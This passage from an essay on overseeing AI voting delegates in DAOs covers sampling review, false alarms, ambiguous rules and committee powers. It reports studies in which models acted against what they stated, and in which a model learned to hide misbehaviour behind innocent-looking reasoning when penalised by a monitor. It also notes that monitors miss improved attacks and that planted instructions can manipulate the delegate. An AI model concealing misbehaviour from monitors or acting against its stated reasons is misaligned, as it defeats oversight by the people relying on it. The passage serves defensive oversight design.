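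*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's investigation of a security incident in its own testing. The model often used invalid arguments that real people were simulated to justify attacking them. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The setting was far from a DAO vote, but the findings show that a model's answer about an action can be a poor guide to what it does.

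Training can make the problem worse. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor caught misbehavior in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehavior. An operator who rewards a delegate for explanations that members like could therefore get more convincing explanations without better votes.

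A delegate's stated reasons can still be informative. In Kaplan's own experiment, fewer than 2 percent of replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer. A published reason can also reveal an obvious fault, such as citing an article that does not exist. People can also test a reason by changing the facts it relies on. If the delegate's stated reason for opposing the conference is that $50,000 would buy publicity, someone can move that money to the workshop and rerun the case several times. If the delegate still votes against in every run, publicity was not the deciding factor.

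### Reviewing a random sample

Automated checks look for faults that somebody anticipated. People reviewing a random sample of votes can find other faults, provided they judge each proposal before seeing the delegate's vote or the reason for it. Otherwise, a persuasive explanation could lead them to accept a vote they would have considered wrong.

If 5 percent of a delegate's votes are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* votes includes at least one faulty vote is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The smallest sample that brings this chance to at least 95 percent is 59 votes. Rarer faults require much larger samples to reach the same chance.

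| Share of votes that are faulty | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures apply when the delegate has cast very many votes and reviewers recognize every faulty one they see. If they recognize only 80 percent, they need to review 74 votes rather than 59. A small DAO needs a smaller sample. If a delegate casts 200 votes in a year and 10 are faulty, a random sample of 51 is enough.

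A random sample of 59 votes with no faults is good evidence that the fault rate is below about 5 percent, but not that it is zero. If one of a delegate's 1,000 votes approves a transfer of the whole treasury, a sample of 59 has only about a 6 percent chance of including it. Random review is good for finding common faults, but people should also check every very large payment or change of permissions.

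### How many alarms are false

Suppose a delegate receives 1,000 proposals and 1 percent are manipulative. A detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 15 percent of flagged proposals are attacks. If the DAO automatically rejected every flagged proposal, it would block about 50 legitimate ones to stop nine attacks.

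But the detector can still save people a lot of work. At 20 minutes each, reading all 1,000 proposals would take about 333 hours. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 20 hours and could uncover nine of the ten attacks. An alarm this accurate is enough reason to have someone read a proposal, but not to reject it.

A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm leaves about eight true alarms and two or three false ones, but about two attacks go undetected instead of one. Two detectors that use similar models would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

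The assumed catch rate of 90 percent may also be too high against a prepared attacker. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which a monitor missed at most 0.5 percent of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23 percent when researchers improved the attacks. A DAO should therefore measure its detector's catch rate using testers who try to beat it.

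### When there is no agreed reading

Planted proposals and human review both need a correct answer to compare with the delegate's vote. A borderline case, such as the conference, may not have one, and a reviewer who marks the vote as faulty may just prefer another reasonable reading.

A DAO can start by separating ambiguous cases from clear ones. Weng and colleagues did so with human labels, treating a case as ambiguous if its label changed between a strict and a lenient standard. About 10 percent of their cases were ambiguous. When equivalent rewrites changed an AI judge's verdict, between 18 and 43 percent of the changes were on clear cases.

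A DAO can detect drift even when nobody knows which reading of the charter is right, because reruns compare the delegate only with its earlier version. Borderline cases can therefore serve as reference cases, although the comparison cannot show whether the old or the new reading is better. To judge that, the DAO needs a standard, and there are at least three ways to provide one.

**A human panel** can read the charter and vote on what it means. The panel's answer has some legitimacy, especially if members elected the panel, and panelists can consider purposes the text leaves unstated. But the process is slow and expensive. If 20 of a DAO's 200 yearly proposals are borderline and five panelists spend an hour on each, the DAO has to pay for 100 hours of work. The answer also depends on who sits on the panel. If the panel splits three to two, recording only the majority's view would make a close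 question look settled. Publishing the split would help members see that a delegate that takes one side in every run shows more certainty than the panel's vote supports.

**Recorded precedent** is easier to apply and makes decisions more predictable. Once an authorized interpreter has decided how much publicity a sponsored event may include, the delegate can apply that ruling to the next event. However, a ruling on a $5,000 meetup may be a poor guide to an $80,000 conference, and an early mistake can bind the DAO for years. Choosing the most similar earlier case can also be as debatable as interpreting the clause itself. To keep the standard from gradually loosening, a DAO can let only its authorized interpreters add precedents and can set a review date for each one.

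**Abstention** lets the delegate avoid claiming an answer that the charter does not provide. Weng and colleagues cite a method in which an AI judge declines to decide when its confidence is too low, with a mathematical guarantee about how reliable the remaining decisions are. But abstaining leaves the delegate's voting power unused in the cases where members may need help. An attacker could also write a proposal vaguely so that the delegate abstains instead of opposing it. At Arbitrum, a recorded abstention counts toward the quorum, so, unlike not voting, it could help such a proposal pass.

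The choice should depend on the stakes. Precedent is probably good enough for small, frequent payments, where consistency matters more than a perfect answer. A large or irreversible decision justifies a panel. Abstention is most useful as a temporary answer, if the delegate gives notice early enough for its token holders to vote themselves.

### What an alarm can trigger

An alarm protects a DAO only if someone can act on it before the proposal takes effect. Each possible response gives someone power that they could misuse or fail to use.

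| Response | Who could use it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the vote or its execution | Any member of a security committee | Someone stalls an urgent repair |
| Replace the delegate's vote with a human vote | The token holders who delegated | Few take part, so a small group controls the votes |
| Veto the proposal | A trusted person or committee | The vetoer blocks honest proposals, or takes a bribe to do nothing |
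| Reduce the delegate's voting power | All token holders, by vote | Rivals weaken a delegate that opposes them |
| Revoke the delegation | Each token holder | False alarms frighten holders into leaving before an important vote |

Since most alarms may be false, the immediate response should be mild and easy to reverse. In the earlier example, a three-day delay would hold up about 50 honest proposals, but it would give people time to read all 59 flagged ones. A veto or a permanent cut in voting power needs stronger evidence, such as a replay in which removing a planted sentence reverses the vote.

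Revoking a delegation after the snapshot does not affect the current vote, so either the delegate's software needs to let people replace its vote while voting is open, or the DAO needs a delay before execution.

Attackers can exploit an automatic response. If an alarm makes the delegate abstain, the attacker in the earlier treasury example could plant an obvious instruction to set it off, removing the delegate's 50 million opposing votes without fooling the model. Delaying the proposal and asking people to decide avoids this problem, provided enough of them respond.

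The number of signatures a committee requires determines how easily an attacker can capture it. If *k* of its *n* members must sign, an attacker needs to control *k* members to misuse the committee's powers, or *n* − *k* + 1 to block their use.

| Power of a five-member committee | Signatures required | Members needed to misuse it | Members needed to prevent its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 1 | 1 | 5 |
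| Veto | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suspending the delegate | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A low threshold suits a short delay because misusing the delay does limited harm, and an attacker would have to silence all five members to prevent one. A DAO should also limit how often each member can delay the same proposal, or one captured member could block it indefinitely. Suspending a delegate for months can shift many votes, so requiring more signatures is reasonable, even though it makes suspension easier to obstruct.

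People other than the operator should be able to see alarms, since an operator who has steered the delegate would ignore them. The delegate should abstain from any vote on its own power. Public records would let members notice misuse. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes a draft standard, ERC-8436, that would record a group's policies, ballots and results and include a procedure for appeals. The standard would not enforce decisions, so a DAO would still need contracts that carry out a delay or a veto.

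Members usually elect the people who hold these powers by token vote, so anyone who can buy or rent enough tokens can influence the result, as vote purchases in Arbitrum's elections show. Staggered terms make it harder to gain control this way. If only two of the five seats are up for election at a time, an attacker who buys one election still lacks the three signatures needed for a veto, and the remaining members have until the next election to respond.
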